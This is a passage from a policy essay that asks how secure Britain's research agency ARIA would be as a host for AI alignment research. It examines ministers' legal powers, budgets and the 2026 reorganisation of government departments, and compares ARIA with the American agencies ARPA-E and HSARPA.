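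A government has good reasons to hold some power of this kind. An alignment team might discover an easy way to remove the safeguards from widely used AI models, and publishing the method could help criminals or hostile states. Solloway said ministers might also ban work with partners from a threatening country or order an end to a particular contract. Baroness Bloomfield, speaking for the government in the Lords, added that a minister might stop ARIA's work on a specific technology.

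Both of them described the power as a way to stop things. Chapman asked whether the government might combine a direction with new grants. Bloomfield replied that ministers did not intend to make ARIA spend money on national-security concerns, and that other organisations would be more appropriate for this. A court might take this assurance into account if it found section 5 unclear. But section 5 does not limit directions to prohibitions, and ARIA's functions include funding research. Redwood's *My intervention in the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill debate* quotes the science minister calling the power "a broad power of direction", to be used only in unlikely circumstances.

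The breadth of this power matters for AI because a government can describe much of the field as a security concern. Onwurah told MPs that whether Britain played a leading role in AI was a question of national security. She was arguing for more scrutiny of directions, but a minister could use the same reasoning to order ARIA to work on more powerful models. Such an order would contradict what Bloomfield told the Lords, and ARIA could challenge it in court, although judges usually give ministers considerable freedom on national security. An order to keep alignment results secret or drop foreign partners seems more likely. It would be easier to justify and could still cut ARIA off from many alignment researchers.

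### Must ministers publish their directions?

Ministers do not have to publish directions or report them to Parliament. Onwurah proposed an annual report listing each direction and the risk behind it. It would have gone to the Intelligence and Security Committee, the MPs and peers who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies and can see secret material. She argued that somebody in Parliament should examine these decisions, especially since the business department had little experience of making them.

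Solloway answered that the committee's remit did not cover the business department and that UKRI had no similar arrangement. Onwurah pressed for a vote and lost. Research Professional News reported that MPs rejected several amendments that day that would have increased public scrutiny of ARIA.

In the Lords, Viscount Stansgate proposed telling both Houses about every direction and then listing it in ARIA's annual report. Bloomfield replied that a minister might have to act "urgently and privately" and that publishing every direction would not be appropriate (Hansard). This is a good argument against Stansgate's proposal but a poor one against Onwurah's, because her committee could have read the details in private. Ministers could also publish the number of directions each year without revealing their contents.

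There seems to be no public record of ministers giving ARIA a direction, and ARIA's account of its governance and main risks in the year to March 2026 does not mention one. This is only weak evidence that ministers have never used the power, since neither they nor ARIA would have to disclose it. Outsiders might not notice the effects either, because ARIA publishes the names of the organisations it funds but can leave out any that are sensitive for national-security reasons.

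### Appointments, dismissals and pay

The Act gives ministers much more control over the board than over ARIA's staff:

| Position | Who makes the appointment | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Chair and other non-executive members | The minister | The minister, on any grounds the minister considers appropriate |
| Government chief scientific adviser | Nobody; the adviser has a seat automatically | Not the minister, while the adviser holds that post |
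| Chief executive and other executive members | The chair, with the minister's consent | ARIA as their employer, or the minister on national-security grounds |
| Programme directors and other staff | ARIA | ARIA |

The minister can dismiss a non-executive for missing meetings for six months, for being unfit to do the job, or for any other reason the minister considers appropriate. The third ground is so broad that it makes the first two almost unnecessary, and it could apparently cover a disagreement over ARIA's priorities.

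Executives have more protection, because the minister can refuse consent to their appointment, or remove them, only on grounds of national security. The minister appointed the first chief executive directly, but under the Act the chair now makes that appointment. ARIA's latest report still describes the chief executive as the minister's appointee. The description may be out of date, but if ministers still make the choice in practice, the Act provides less protection than it appears to.

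A minister who wanted ARIA to change direction could replace the chair, wait for the chief executive's term to end and rely on the new chair to find a sympathetic successor. A chief executive can serve at most two terms of up to five years each. Kathleen Fisher's current term as chief executive ends in February 2031, after the next general election, which must take place by August 2029. Several non-executives have terms that run into 2030. Waiting for these terms to end would delay a new government's changes, but the government could dismiss the non-executives sooner.

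Ministers can also have a seat to fill early if a board member resigns. Strive Masiyiwa, a telecoms entrepreneur, was due to serve as a non-executive board member until April 2030, but ARIA reported that he had resigned in May 2026.

The minister also has some control over pay, because ARIA needs the minister's consent for the terms it offers executives and other staff. In September 2022 the chancellor agreed that ARIA could exceed the Treasury's normal limits on senior pay for 24 positions over ten years, 20 for programme managers, scientists and heads of units and four for executives. An alignment programme would need this flexibility because AI companies pay so well. But the permission comes from the Treasury, not the Act, and if a government let it lapse, keeping good alignment researchers could become much harder.

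### What the ten-year clause can and cannot do

Section 8 prevents ministers from dissolving ARIA by regulation until ten years after the Act passed. The Act became law on 24 February 2022 (UK Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill returns to the Lords*, 2022). From 2032, a minister can dissolve ARIA this way after consulting it and anyone else the minister thinks appropriate. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but ARIA cannot veto them. The regulations can also transfer ARIA's property and staff to another organisation. The framework document schedules a formal review of ARIA for 2032.

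Section 8 protects ARIA less than it seems to, because it creates the minister's power to dissolve the agency and only delays its use until 2032. Without the section, a minister would need a new Act to dissolve ARIA, even after that date. Lord Fox gave notice that he would oppose the whole section, but it stayed in the Act. A permanent alignment agency would probably be safer without such a section.

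The ten-year clause does not bind Parliament. A government with a reliable majority could pass an Act next year to abolish ARIA or limit its functions to industrial research. Having to defend the change in public and find time for the debates may deter a government that is only mildly dissatisfied, but it would be much less of an obstacle to one that cared strongly.

A minister can also keep ARIA in existence but cut its grant until it can do very little, because section 4 sets no minimum. Arguing for transparency in the debate on whether freedom-of-information law should cover ARIA, Chapman warned that the ten-year protection would "count for nothing" if political pressure built up against the agency. Her point applies to money as well. Section 8 would not apply if ARIA closed its alignment work and kept its other programmes.

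The Act allows ARIA to accept gifts, borrow, and form companies and joint ventures, so a charitable foundation could help pay for an alignment programme after a minister had cut ARIA's grant. Treasury rules would restrict borrowing, and ARIA would need approval for unusual financial arrangements. A large donor might also want a say in the research. Even so, ARIA could have a second source of funding, which British AI researchers lacked in the 1970s.

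## How has ARIA fared through changes of government?

ARIA has come through each change of government with its Act intact and its budget growing. It has worked under three prime ministers since it opened in January 2023, and the July 2024 election brought the opposition to power. There is no public evidence that any minister has tried to abolish it or push it toward other goals. Its history is therefore good evidence of how governments treat an agency they like, but much weaker evidence of what a hostile government could do.

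### Five prime ministers and three departments

Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, had argued for years that Britain should copy the ARPA of the 1960s, and Johnson's government promised £800 million to do it. Cummings left Downing Street in November 2020, before ministers had introduced a bill to create the agency. They went ahead with the plan after he left, so it evidently had support beyond one adviser.

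| Prime minister | Department responsible for ARIA | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| Boris Johnson, 2019–22 | Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy | Parliament passed the Act; ministers chose Matt Clifford as chair and Ilan Gur as chief executive |
| Liz Truss, September–October 2022 | Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy | ARIA had not yet opened |
| Rishi Sunak, 2022–24 | Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, then DSIT from February 2023 | ARIA opened and hired its first programme directors |
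| Keir Starmer, 2024–26 | DSIT | ARIA's budget rose; Kathleen Fisher succeeded Gur |
| Andy Burnham, since July 2026 | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | The government broke up DSIT |

Sunak created DSIT within weeks of ARIA's opening, and the change of department did not obviously hold the agency back. Clifford told MPs that ARIA had been delayed because it could not legally come into being without a chief financial officer, and the person it wanted had to work out a very long notice period elsewhere (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025).

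### Labour in opposition and in office

Labour accepted the idea of ARIA but wanted a climate mission and closer scrutiny. During the Bill's committee stage, Chi Onwurah, then Labour's science spokesperson, welcomed a witness's description of oversight "as being an enabler rather than a burden" (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Second sitting) Debate*, 2021). Labour lost those arguments, and the Bill left the Lords largely unchanged, according to Research Professional News' *Liberal Democrat and Labour peers raise questions about ‘high-risk, high-reward’ funder*.

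After July 2024 Labour had the majority to rewrite the Act but left it unchanged. Onwurah became chair of the Commons science committee. When Clifford and Gur appeared before her in September 2025, she still asked why ARIA should be exempt from freedom-of-information law when DARPA is not. But she called the range of ARIA's programmes very impressive and ended by asking how her committee could best support the agency through scrutiny.

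Supporters in the new government probably helped ARIA, but an agency cannot count on having them. Patrick Vallance, Labour's science minister, had said as outgoing chief scientific adviser that people should "leave ARIA alone" and let its chief executive fail at some things. Clifford had advised both the Sunak and Starmer governments on AI.

At the same hearing, Kit Malthouse, a Conservative former minister, asked how much control officials had in practice. He knew from other public bodies that departments often interfere when a body asks for the next instalment of its budget. Clifford replied that ARIA explains what the money is for but does not need approval each time. Gur said these conversations were between finance staff and did not cover programmes. Malthouse then asked whether DSIT had demanded savings during the previous year's search for cuts across government, and Clifford said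 it had not. Clifford and Gur had reason to be polite about their funder, but neither complained even though Malthouse gave them several openings.

### The 2025 settlement

In June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised ARIA at least £1 billion over four years, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025). ARIA's slow early spending had evidently not put the Treasury off. DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures in October:

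| £ million | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| AISI | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| UKRI | 8,811 | 9,220 | 9,589 | 9,791 | 9,986 |

ARIA, which can fund almost any science, has a four-year budget of £1.22 billion. Its annual budget would more than double by 2029/30, while UKRI's would grow by 13% and AISI's would fall by 9%, before allowing for inflation. AISI is the public body whose work is closest to alignment, and DSIT said its funding would maintain its current operations.

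DSIT said to treat these plans as a guide. It kept the right to move money from work that was not delivering to work that would "drive growth or deliver impact". It also promised to look for opportunities to give ARIA more. For the first year, 2026/27, DSIT asked Parliament for £220.0 million for ARIA, as planned.

The settlement does not tie ARIA's money to any field. The government funded its own priorities separately, including £500 million for a programme to speed up its "missions", according to CaSE's *R&D in the 2025 Spending Review*. It also increased its control over UKRI. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), Vallance said UKRI would spend £14.5 billion on curiosity-driven research, £8.3 billion on government and social priorities and £7.4 billion on support for companies. He said the last two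 had "an industrial strategy bias", though experts would still choose the individual research projects.

ARIA escaped this treatment. Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2025), a summary of evidence to another Commons committee, describes it as making unfashionable long-term bets that the industrial strategy does not directly require. The ARIA Act's limits on ministers partly explain the difference. ARIA's small size may also have helped. Its budget was about 2% of UKRI's in 2025/26, so a minister who wanted to steer British science had little reason to start there. That share would rise to 4% by 2029/30.

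ARIA's contracts would do little to keep a programme going if funding stopped. In March 2026 ARIA had research agreements worth £514.1 million, many lasting several years, but it can end future payments on 60 days' notice. This lets ARIA drop failing projects quickly. It also means a new chief executive, or one facing a budget cut, could close a safety programme within a few months without breaking a contract.

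### The climate-cooling dispute

ARIA came closest to a political fight over its choice of research in 2025, when its Exploring Climate Cooling programme, which funds research into deliberately cooling the Earth, drew strong public objections. Gur told MPs that ARIA had responded by publishing the programme's proposals and contracts. A committee of outside experts could see everything and criticise the work in public, but could not stop it.

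Clifford thanked the science secretary for an "extremely robust defence of ARIA's independence" and considered the dispute a crucial test that ARIA and the government had passed. The programme continued, and ARIA later corrected an MP who thought part of it had closed.

Peter Kyle, then science secretary, had announced AISI's narrower remit in a speech that February. He treated two bodies under the same department very differently within a few months, which fits the view that ARIA's legal status protected it. But Kyle also chose to defend the research, and a minister who disliked the programme might have pressured the board instead.

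### From Gur to Fisher

Gur left in early 2026. He told MPs that ARIA limits its leaders' terms by design, and that a settled budget made it a good time to hand over. Nothing suggests that ministers pushed him out, whereas the first Bush administration did push Craig Fields out of DARPA.

His successor, Fisher, had overseen a $500 million portfolio of more than 50 programmes at DARPA, and Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) predicted that this background would raise questions about a shift toward defence. It pointed to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, which had just made defence one of its main challenges after ministers said they wanted this. The Turing is a charity outside government, but its formal independence had not kept ministers' wishes from influencing its agenda. ARIA replied that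 its mission "stays the same".

ARIA's programmes so far support that reply. In the year to March 2026 it approved eight new ones, including programmes on broad protection against respiratory viruses, tools for repairing mitochondrial DNA, and helping wild species adapt to a changing environment. Another aims to build cheap, autonomous platforms that can stay in the atmosphere for long periods. Armed forces might well want these, but ARIA presents the programme as a way to improve weather and climate predictions.

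These programmes are weak evidence of Fisher's own preferences, however, because the new directors behind most of them joined in April 2025, ten months before she did. Gur expected ARIA to recruit a new group of directors roughly every other year, and the people Fisher chooses will be better evidence.

### The break-up of the science ministry

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. ARIA had just published accounts in which it named DSIT as its future funder and said it expected "no changes to our role". The Cabinet Office fact sheet on the reorganisation does not mention ARIA. The agency moved with the rest of the science budget to the former business and trade department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST).

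The legal change for ARIA was small. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, could take over the minister's powers without a new Act. ARIA kept its staff, contracts and board because they belong to the corporation. Its framework document still named DSIT, and updating it would give the new department a chance to renegotiate the document's promises of independence.

AISI had no separate legal existence, so the prime minister could reassign its staff, budget and work to the Cabinet Office. Other bodies without their own legal identity had already lost their separate status under Starmer. Building Digital UK, which extends broadband to areas that commercial providers neglect, became part of DSIT in November 2025, and DSIT planned to absorb the UK Space Agency in April 2026. Ministers would have needed an Act of Parliament to end ARIA's separate status before 2032.

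Where the bodies now sit in government matters more than the formalities of the transfer. AISI now sits beside an AI Taskforce, whose job is to drive the government's AI strategy and unlock opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". The fact sheet says AISI and AI strategy were moved to deliver a "step change" in the civil service's use of AI, and it does not mention safety research. Being close to the prime minister could give AISI's warnings more weight, but the teams it works beside are now responsible for getting AI into use quickly.

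ARIA's new department, DBIST, is to focus on emerging sectors as part of a "reindustrialisation agenda" and support firms from early research to expansion. A year earlier, Onwurah had asked whether ARIA contacted Reynolds, who was also business secretary then, when its work might create a new industry. Clifford answered that ARIA usually went through DSIT. Reynolds's department now decides ARIA's budget. Its industrial focus differs from DSIT's only in degree, since DSIT's last secretary of state, Liz Kendall, also called economic growth her first priority.

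In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) worried more about confusion than redirection. The culture department took over the government's AI incubator, while the business department took over frontier technologies and AI adoption in the wider economy. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, began attending cabinet, but Ball could not tell how much of this work Narayan would oversee. One consultant had given up on getting any work done with the government before September or October. ARIA and AISI signed a collaboration agreement in July 2025, when they shared a department, but they now answer to different ones.

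### Signs of redirection

Neither body has announced a change of purpose since the move. That is weak evidence, because less than five months have passed and most ARIA programmes run for three to five years. Earlier decisions provide slightly more evidence.

ARIA's accounts show that spending on Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area that includes Safeguarded AI, rose from £2.3 million in 2024/25 to £14.6 million in 2025/26. Spending on Nature Computes Better, the computing hardware area that includes Scaling Compute, rose from £6.5 million to £23.1 million. Safety spending grew faster, though hardware still received more. Hardware spending could easily become the faster-growing of the two, since ARIA announced its £50 million hardware testbed only two months before the year ended.

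Ministers' public statements about ARIA have been bland. Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2026) records Narayan telling Parliament in May 2026 that ARIA funds transformational research with long-term benefits, in fields from AI to climate. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, which announced ARIA's larger budget, gave only one example of the agency's work, robots that might help with adult social care. That choice may reflect what ministers find easy to defend, but ARIA had started its robotics programme before the announcement.

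There is no public sign that DSIT or DBIST has attached conditions to ARIA's grant to favour a particular field, though private pressure on the board would be harder to spot.

### An easy test so far

Only one of these changes of prime minister put a different party in power, and that party gave ARIA more money. The agency has also never had to defend itself during a deep cut to science spending. The reorganisation of July 2026 tested its legal form, which worked as intended. But Burnham aimed to rearrange ministries, and he would probably have had no reason to fight ARIA even if it had been easy to absorb.

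Fisher told peers in September 2026 that, unlike DARPA, "Aria still has to prove its existence", according to Times Higher Education. She will have to do so while its cost rises. The plan gives ARIA an extra £80 million in 2027/28, and a department devoted to industrial growth must decide whether to honour it. Clifford's resignation also left ministers to appoint a new chair four years earlier than they had expected.

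## How did ARPA-E survive presidents who tried to abolish it?

ARPA-E survived because Congress sets its budget and refused to close it. Donald Trump is the only president who has asked to abolish it, and he did so in all four budgets he proposed in his first term. In his second term he has asked to cut its budget by around half. Congress has protected the agency's existence well but its individual projects much less well, and has mostly left the choice of topics to the agency and the administration.

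Congress authorised ARPA-E in 2007 as part of the Department of Energy (DOE) but gave it no money until the economic stimulus law of 2009. By June 2026 it had provided $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026). Its broad legal goals, as the National Academies summarise them, are to strengthen energy and economic security and keep the United States ahead in energy technology. It is meant to do this by reducing energy imports and emissions, improving efficiency, dealing with nuclear waste and making energy infrastructure more resilient.

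### What presidents asked for and what Congress gave

A president's budget is only a request to Congress. The appropriations from 2019 to 2026 in this table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026). Each fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | President who made the request | Request ($ million) | Appropriation ($ million) |
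|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Trump | Abolition | 353 |
| 2019 | Trump | Abolition | 366 |
| 2020 | Trump | Abolition | 425 |
| 2021 | Trump | Abolition | 427 |
| 2022 | Biden | 500 | 450 |
| 2023 | Biden | 700 | 470 |
| 2024 | Biden | 650 | 460 |
| 2025 | Biden | 450 | 460 |
| 2026 | Trump | 200 | 350 |
| 2027 | Trump | 200 | House committee approved 300 |

Presidents' annual budget requests for ARPA-E ranged from nothing to $700 million, while Congress appropriated between $350 million and $470 million. Congress gave President Biden less than he requested in three years out of four, so it seems to have had its own view of how big the agency should be.

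The budget has been less secure since 2025. The 2026 appropriation was $150 million above Trump's request but $110 million below the previous year's, and slightly below the 2018 figure even before adjusting for inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee then approved $300 million for 2027. If that becomes law, ARPA-E will have lost 35% of its budget in two years, even though Congress never accepted the president's number. A very low request may still pull the final figure down, though a Republican Congress looking for savings might have made some of these cuts anyway.

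### Why Congress kept paying

The first Trump administration argued in 2017 that the "private sector is better positioned" to pay for disruptive energy research, as Inside Climate News reported. Many Republicans disagreed. Their party controlled both chambers in 2017 and 2018, yet Congress raised ARPA-E's budget twice, from $306 million to $353 million and then $366 million. One of the agency's strongest supporters was Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for the energy budget. In December 2020 Trump signed the Energy Act, which expanded ARPA-E's goals, even though his budget still proposed to abolish the agency.

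Those broad goals gave members of Congress different reasons to support ARPA-E. A member who cared little about climate change could still want better nuclear reactors or fewer energy imports. Many members also have a local university or company to defend. C3 Solutions' *ARPA-E* (2026), a paper from a conservative energy group, counts more than 1,750 projects across nearly every state. These local interests probably helped ARPA-E survive, but their effect is hard to separate from that of sincere belief in the research.

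ARPA-E's broad purpose seems to have protected it better than a narrow one would have. The House committee that approved $300 million for ARPA-E in 2027 also accepted Trump's request to give nothing to the Energy Department's wind and solar research, which had received $320 million the year before. ARPA-E can also fund wind and solar, but its supporters don't have to defend it as a wind and solar agency.

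Congress had also asked for an outside review and allowed the reviewers to recommend closing the agency. They instead supported keeping it, and the National Academies' *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, which announced their findings in August 2026, called for reliable funding. Companies that won ARPA-E awards went on to obtain more patents and more outside money than companies that applied and lost, though this comparison may exaggerate ARPA-E's effect because it presumably picked some companies that would have done well anyway. At least 173 companies grew out of its projects and raised $15.2 billion from private investors, according to *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026). Supporters can show results like these to a sceptical colleague, but alignment researchers would struggle to produce anything similar.

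### The money held back in 2017

A president who expects to lose a budget vote can try to withhold the money instead. In his May 2017 budget, Trump asked Congress to cancel about $46 million that ARPA-E had not yet committed to projects, and to let the agency use another $45 million to close itself down by mid-2019. Congress had agreed to neither request, but DOE told ARPA-E to hold back all $91 million, equivalent to nearly 30% of the agency's appropriation for the year.

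Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to withhold money that Congress has appropriated must first send Congress a special message explaining why. The president may delay spending only for limited reasons, such as preparing for contingencies or saving money through greater efficiency. The president may propose cancelling the money for any reason, including policy, but must release it unless Congress passes a law cancelling it within 45 days of session.

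Trump had sent no message. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, took up the matter, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *GAO Finds Trump Administration Illegally withheld ARPA-E Funds* (2017). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, began asking questions in September. ARPA-E officials confirmed that they were withholding the money on DOE's instructions. DOE's lawyers later acknowledged only "limited oral conversations" about this. But they told the officials involved what the law required, and DOE released the money.

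In December, GAO's *Impoundment of the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Appropriation Resulting from Legislative Proposals* (2017) concluded that the withholding had broken the law. GAO took no further action because the money was available again. The system worked within a few months, but only because ARPA-E's staff answered GAO's questions and the department's lawyers accepted the law.

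The terms of the appropriation also helped. ARPA-E's project money stays available until the agency spends it, so it did not expire during the delay. ARIA loses any grant money it has not drawn by the end of the year, so it could permanently lose funding in a similar delay.

### Cancellations and delays since 2025

In Trump's second term, the administration has stopped asking for ARPA-E's abolition and put more pressure on its projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Termination of 223 Projects, Saving Over $7.5 Billion* (October 2025) listed ARPA-E among the offices whose awards it was ending. The department said the projects did not do enough for the nation's energy needs, were not economically viable or would not repay taxpayers. The Business Download reported on a longer list then in circulation, which included five ARPA-E projects worth $46 million out of a total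 of about $24 billion. ARPA-E therefore lost little compared with other offices, partly because its grants are small.

The companies affected had few good options. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration* explains that the Supreme Court sent disputes over individual awards to the Court of Federal Claims, which can order compensation but cannot restore a grant. A start-up may run out of money before it gets a ruling. A coalition of energy and environmental groups persuaded a judge to block seven of the department's cancellations as politically motivated, but hundreds of others remained in effect.

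Delays affected many more projects. DOE's science and energy innovation offices, which include ARPA-E, committed only 2% of their available money in 2025, compared with 28% to 38% in each of the previous three years. Kizer, Smith and colleagues (2026) calculated these figures in *DOE's 2025 in Review* for a foundation led by Ernest Moniz, an energy secretary under President Obama. Most of the money belonged to programmes much larger than ARPA-E, so the figures are a poor guide to how much ARPA-E slowed down. In April 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, released nearly 2,000 paused awards, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities*.

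ARPA-E also seems to have kept a larger share of its staff than the rest of the Department of Energy (DOE). DOE lost almost a fifth of its federal employees through a single resignation scheme in 2025. ARPA-E's budget documents allow for the equivalent of 71 full-time staff in 2024, 67 in 2025 and 63 in 2026. These are planning figures, and actual staffing may be lower.

Congress responded in its 2026 appropriation by barring DOE from ending an award on the grounds that it "no longer effectuates program goals or agency priorities". DOE must also give the appropriations committees three business days' notice before it ends an award of more than $1 million. The ban covers only that one reason, so DOE could still cite economic reasons, as it did in part for the October cancellations.

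### Can a president refuse to spend the money?

The legal protection that worked in 2017 has become less certain. In July 2025, GAO found that DOE had broken the Impoundment Control Act again, this time by withholding money meant to help schools save energy (Dabbs 2025, *DOE broke impoundment act by blocking school funds, GAO finds*). The White House budget office had also taken down data showing when it released money to agencies, which GAO normally uses to check for illegal withholding. GAO said the office had a duty to publish the data.

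Columbia Law School's *Appropriated, but Unobligated* explains that the head of GAO can sue the administration to release money under the Impoundment Control Act. But in *Global Health Council v. Trump*, a 2025 foreign aid case, a federal appeals court ruled that the groups involved could not use the Act to get their grants. In February 2026, Kizer and colleagues still listed whether the president can withhold appropriated money as an open question for the Supreme Court. If presidents gain a general right to do so, ARPA-E's supporters in Congress could win every budget vote and still be unable to get the money spent.

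### Did the agenda survive?

ARPA-E's early grants, under President Obama, went to technologies like solar panels, biofuel crops and batteries for hybrid cars. During Trump's first term the agency put more into advanced nuclear reactors and fusion, but it started a programme on floating offshore wind turbines too. In 2019 it gave $1.2 million to Fervo, a geothermal company that now has deals to power Google's data centres. Under Biden it funded work on cutting methane emissions and removing carbon dioxide from the ocean, and also on recycling nuclear fuel.

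The first Trump administration changed ARPA-E's agenda surprisingly little, possibly because officials who wanted to close the agency had little interest in using it. ARPA-E also invites ideas on any energy technology every three years. It kept to this schedule under both Trump and Biden, with calls in 2018, 2021 and 2024, and plans another in 2027.

Trump's second administration has taken more interest in what ARPA-E can do for it. In the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), ARPA-E's mission includes "reliable, firm power", meaning power available around the clock, and its programmes support the goal of "energy dominance". The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* repeats both phrases. Neither document mentions climate or emissions, although reducing emissions is still one of ARPA-E's legal goals. The 2027 request would refocus the agency on priorities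 including AI, fusion fuels and critical minerals, according to ASME's *President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of Energy*.

Some of this change has good technical reasons. Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries are far cheaper than they were in 2009 and no longer need an agency that specialises in risky ideas. The National Academies' reviewers also recommended moving on from renewables and electric vehicles, as Grist reported, and suggested fusion, storage that lasts for months, and ways to make steel and cement without carbon emissions. ARPA-E already funds fusion and long-duration storage. Both would reduce emissions, but they also fit a policy of producing more energy.

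Steel and cement will be a better test, because making them without emissions is valuable mainly for limiting climate change. An administration that does not care about climate has little reason to pay for it. So far, the administration has stopped citing climate as a reason to fund ARPA-E, but many of the technologies that would help with climate remain. An alignment programme could similarly keep its work on making AI reliable, which the armed forces and companies want anyway, and lose the work whose only purpose is to prevent a loss of control.

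Congress has few ways to stop a president from changing what ARPA-E funds. It gives the agency one sum for all the activities the law allows, and specifies a separate amount only for running costs. Programmes last about three years, so a president can replace most of them within a single term without cancelling anything. Some change also comes from inside the agency. The National Academies' review found that ARPA-E now hires more people late in their careers and from national laboratories, and fewer whose experience is only in industry. The review recommended that the agency reward its managers for taking risks.

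A president can also hurt the technologies ARPA-E funds by changing the market for them, since the agency has no built-in buyer. Natron Energy used an ARPA-E grant to develop sodium-ion batteries and planned a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina. Grist reports that investors lost interest in electric vehicles after Trump's re-election, and the company closed in 2025.

ARPA-E is still starting new work. *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* (Patel, 2 December 2026) reports on a scheme to make quicker funding decisions about exploratory research.

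### Why Britain cannot rely on the same protection

ARPA-E's main protection is Congress's ability to defy the president over money. Members of the president's party can vote for a larger ARPA-E budget without putting the administration at risk. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so ministers can count on the votes to pass the budget they propose.

Commons rules are another obstacle because only ministers can propose public spending. MPs can vote to reduce or reject a department's budget, so they could not add £100 million for ARIA. A government that lost a vote on its main spending plans might fall, and few of its own MPs would risk that to save a research agency. The Lords have almost no power over public spending.

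Parliament's approval also differs from an American appropriation because it limits what a department may spend without requiring the department to spend it. A minister could give ARIA less than planned without sending Parliament a special message, and no equivalent of the Impoundment Control Act would require the minister to release the money. Spreading ARIA's projects around the country might give more MPs a reason to object, but they would have to appeal to the government that made the cut.

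A minority government would have less control, and a small party could demand money for ARIA in return for its votes. But minority governments are too rare in Britain for anyone to plan a long research programme around them.

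## Does it matter where in government such an agency sits?

An agency's place in government matters because it determines who controls the money, who the director answers to and whose problems the staff hear about every day. These matter more than which department the agency belongs to. HSARPA, the American research agency for homeland security, was several levels down in a department that wanted usable equipment quickly. By 2007 it had less than a tenth of the money its founding law allowed for. ARPA-H, the health agency, was much better protected from the institution around it, but that did not stop a new president from dismissing its director.

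### How HSARPA lost its money and independence

Congress created HSARPA in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which also set up the Department of Homeland Security. Under the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security*, HSARPA's director runs a fund meant partly to promote "revolutionary changes in technologies". Congress authorised $500 million for the fund in the 2003 fiscal year, but the money itself had to come from an appropriation. The law also directed the fund to more ordinary work, such as testing equipment and getting prototypes into use, and reserved at least a tenth of it for joint work with the Coast Guard until 2005.

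HSARPA's director reported to the under secretary who ran the department's Science and Technology Directorate, not to the head of the department. That put HSARPA inside a larger research organisation with its own priorities. The department asked for $350 million for the fund in 2004, almost half of the directorate's requested budget. However, Morgan (2003), in *Research and Development in the Department of Homeland Security*, pointed out that HSARPA was "not a separate program" and would manage research that belonged to the directorate's other programmes.

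According to *The DHS Directorate of Science and Technology* (Shea and Morgan, 2009), a planning and budget office held the money for each subject, such as biological threats or explosives, while the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA) managed the projects that companies and universities carried out. An HSARPA project manager therefore reported to one office and got money from another. The directorate's budgets from 2003 to 2007 had no line for HSARPA or its fund. HSARPA's managers therefore lacked the control over money that a DARPA program manager has.

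In 2004 the directorate was also putting about 90% of its resources into immediate needs (Government Executive, 2004). That was understandable so soon after the attacks of September 11, but it left little for research that might take ten years. Bonvillian writes in *IARPA* that many of HSARPA's first staff came from DARPA and left in frustration.

By 2006 the Senate Appropriations Committee was calling the directorate "a rudderless ship". Jay Cohen, who took over as under secretary that August, moved HSARPA's conventional research to other divisions and made HSARPA a small unit for risky projects. This was closer to what DARPA's admirers had wanted, but HSARPA received only $38 million in 2007, about 4% of the directorate's budget. DARPA received about 80 times as much. The Congressional Research Service's *The DHS S&T Directorate* (2014) concludes that HSARPA was now too small to take on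 the kind of projects that DARPA could.

Cohen's successor, Tara O'Toole, reversed the change and put most of the directorate's research back under HSARPA. Bonvillian describes this as an attempt to re-establish the agency. HSARPA grew, but the Congressional Research Service found that most of the work was again conventional and only moderately risky. A panel rated every project at least once a year, partly on how likely it was to succeed. Between 2010 and 2012 the directorate went from 250 projects to 75, though budget cuts were part of the reason.

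O'Toole also introduced Apex projects, in which the head of an operational agency, such as the Secret Service, would bring the directorate an urgent problem and sign a charter with the under secretary. Researchers would stay involved until the solution was in use. Congress liked the arrangement. Apex projects address a weakness of the ARPA model, that nobody may want the result, but they do so by letting the operational agency choose the problem.

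HSARPA thus had a different role under each of three under secretaries, and Congress did not have to change the law for any of these roles. The reorganisations do not seem to have solved the directorate's problems. According to Physics Today's *Homeland Security Department R&D programs are scattered and uncoordinated, report says*, the directorate came 299th out of 300 in a survey of the best places to work in the federal government.

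Bonvillian writes that the first Trump administration moved away from HSARPA. Tollefson's *The rise of ARPA-everything* (2021) reports his view that managers had no room to fail and that the effort eventually collapsed. HSARPA is still in the US Code, and in 2015 Congress gave it the additional purpose of research to help investigators of child exploitation. Remaining in law has evidently done very little to preserve the agency that Congress described in 2002.

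### The same department can be a good or a bad host

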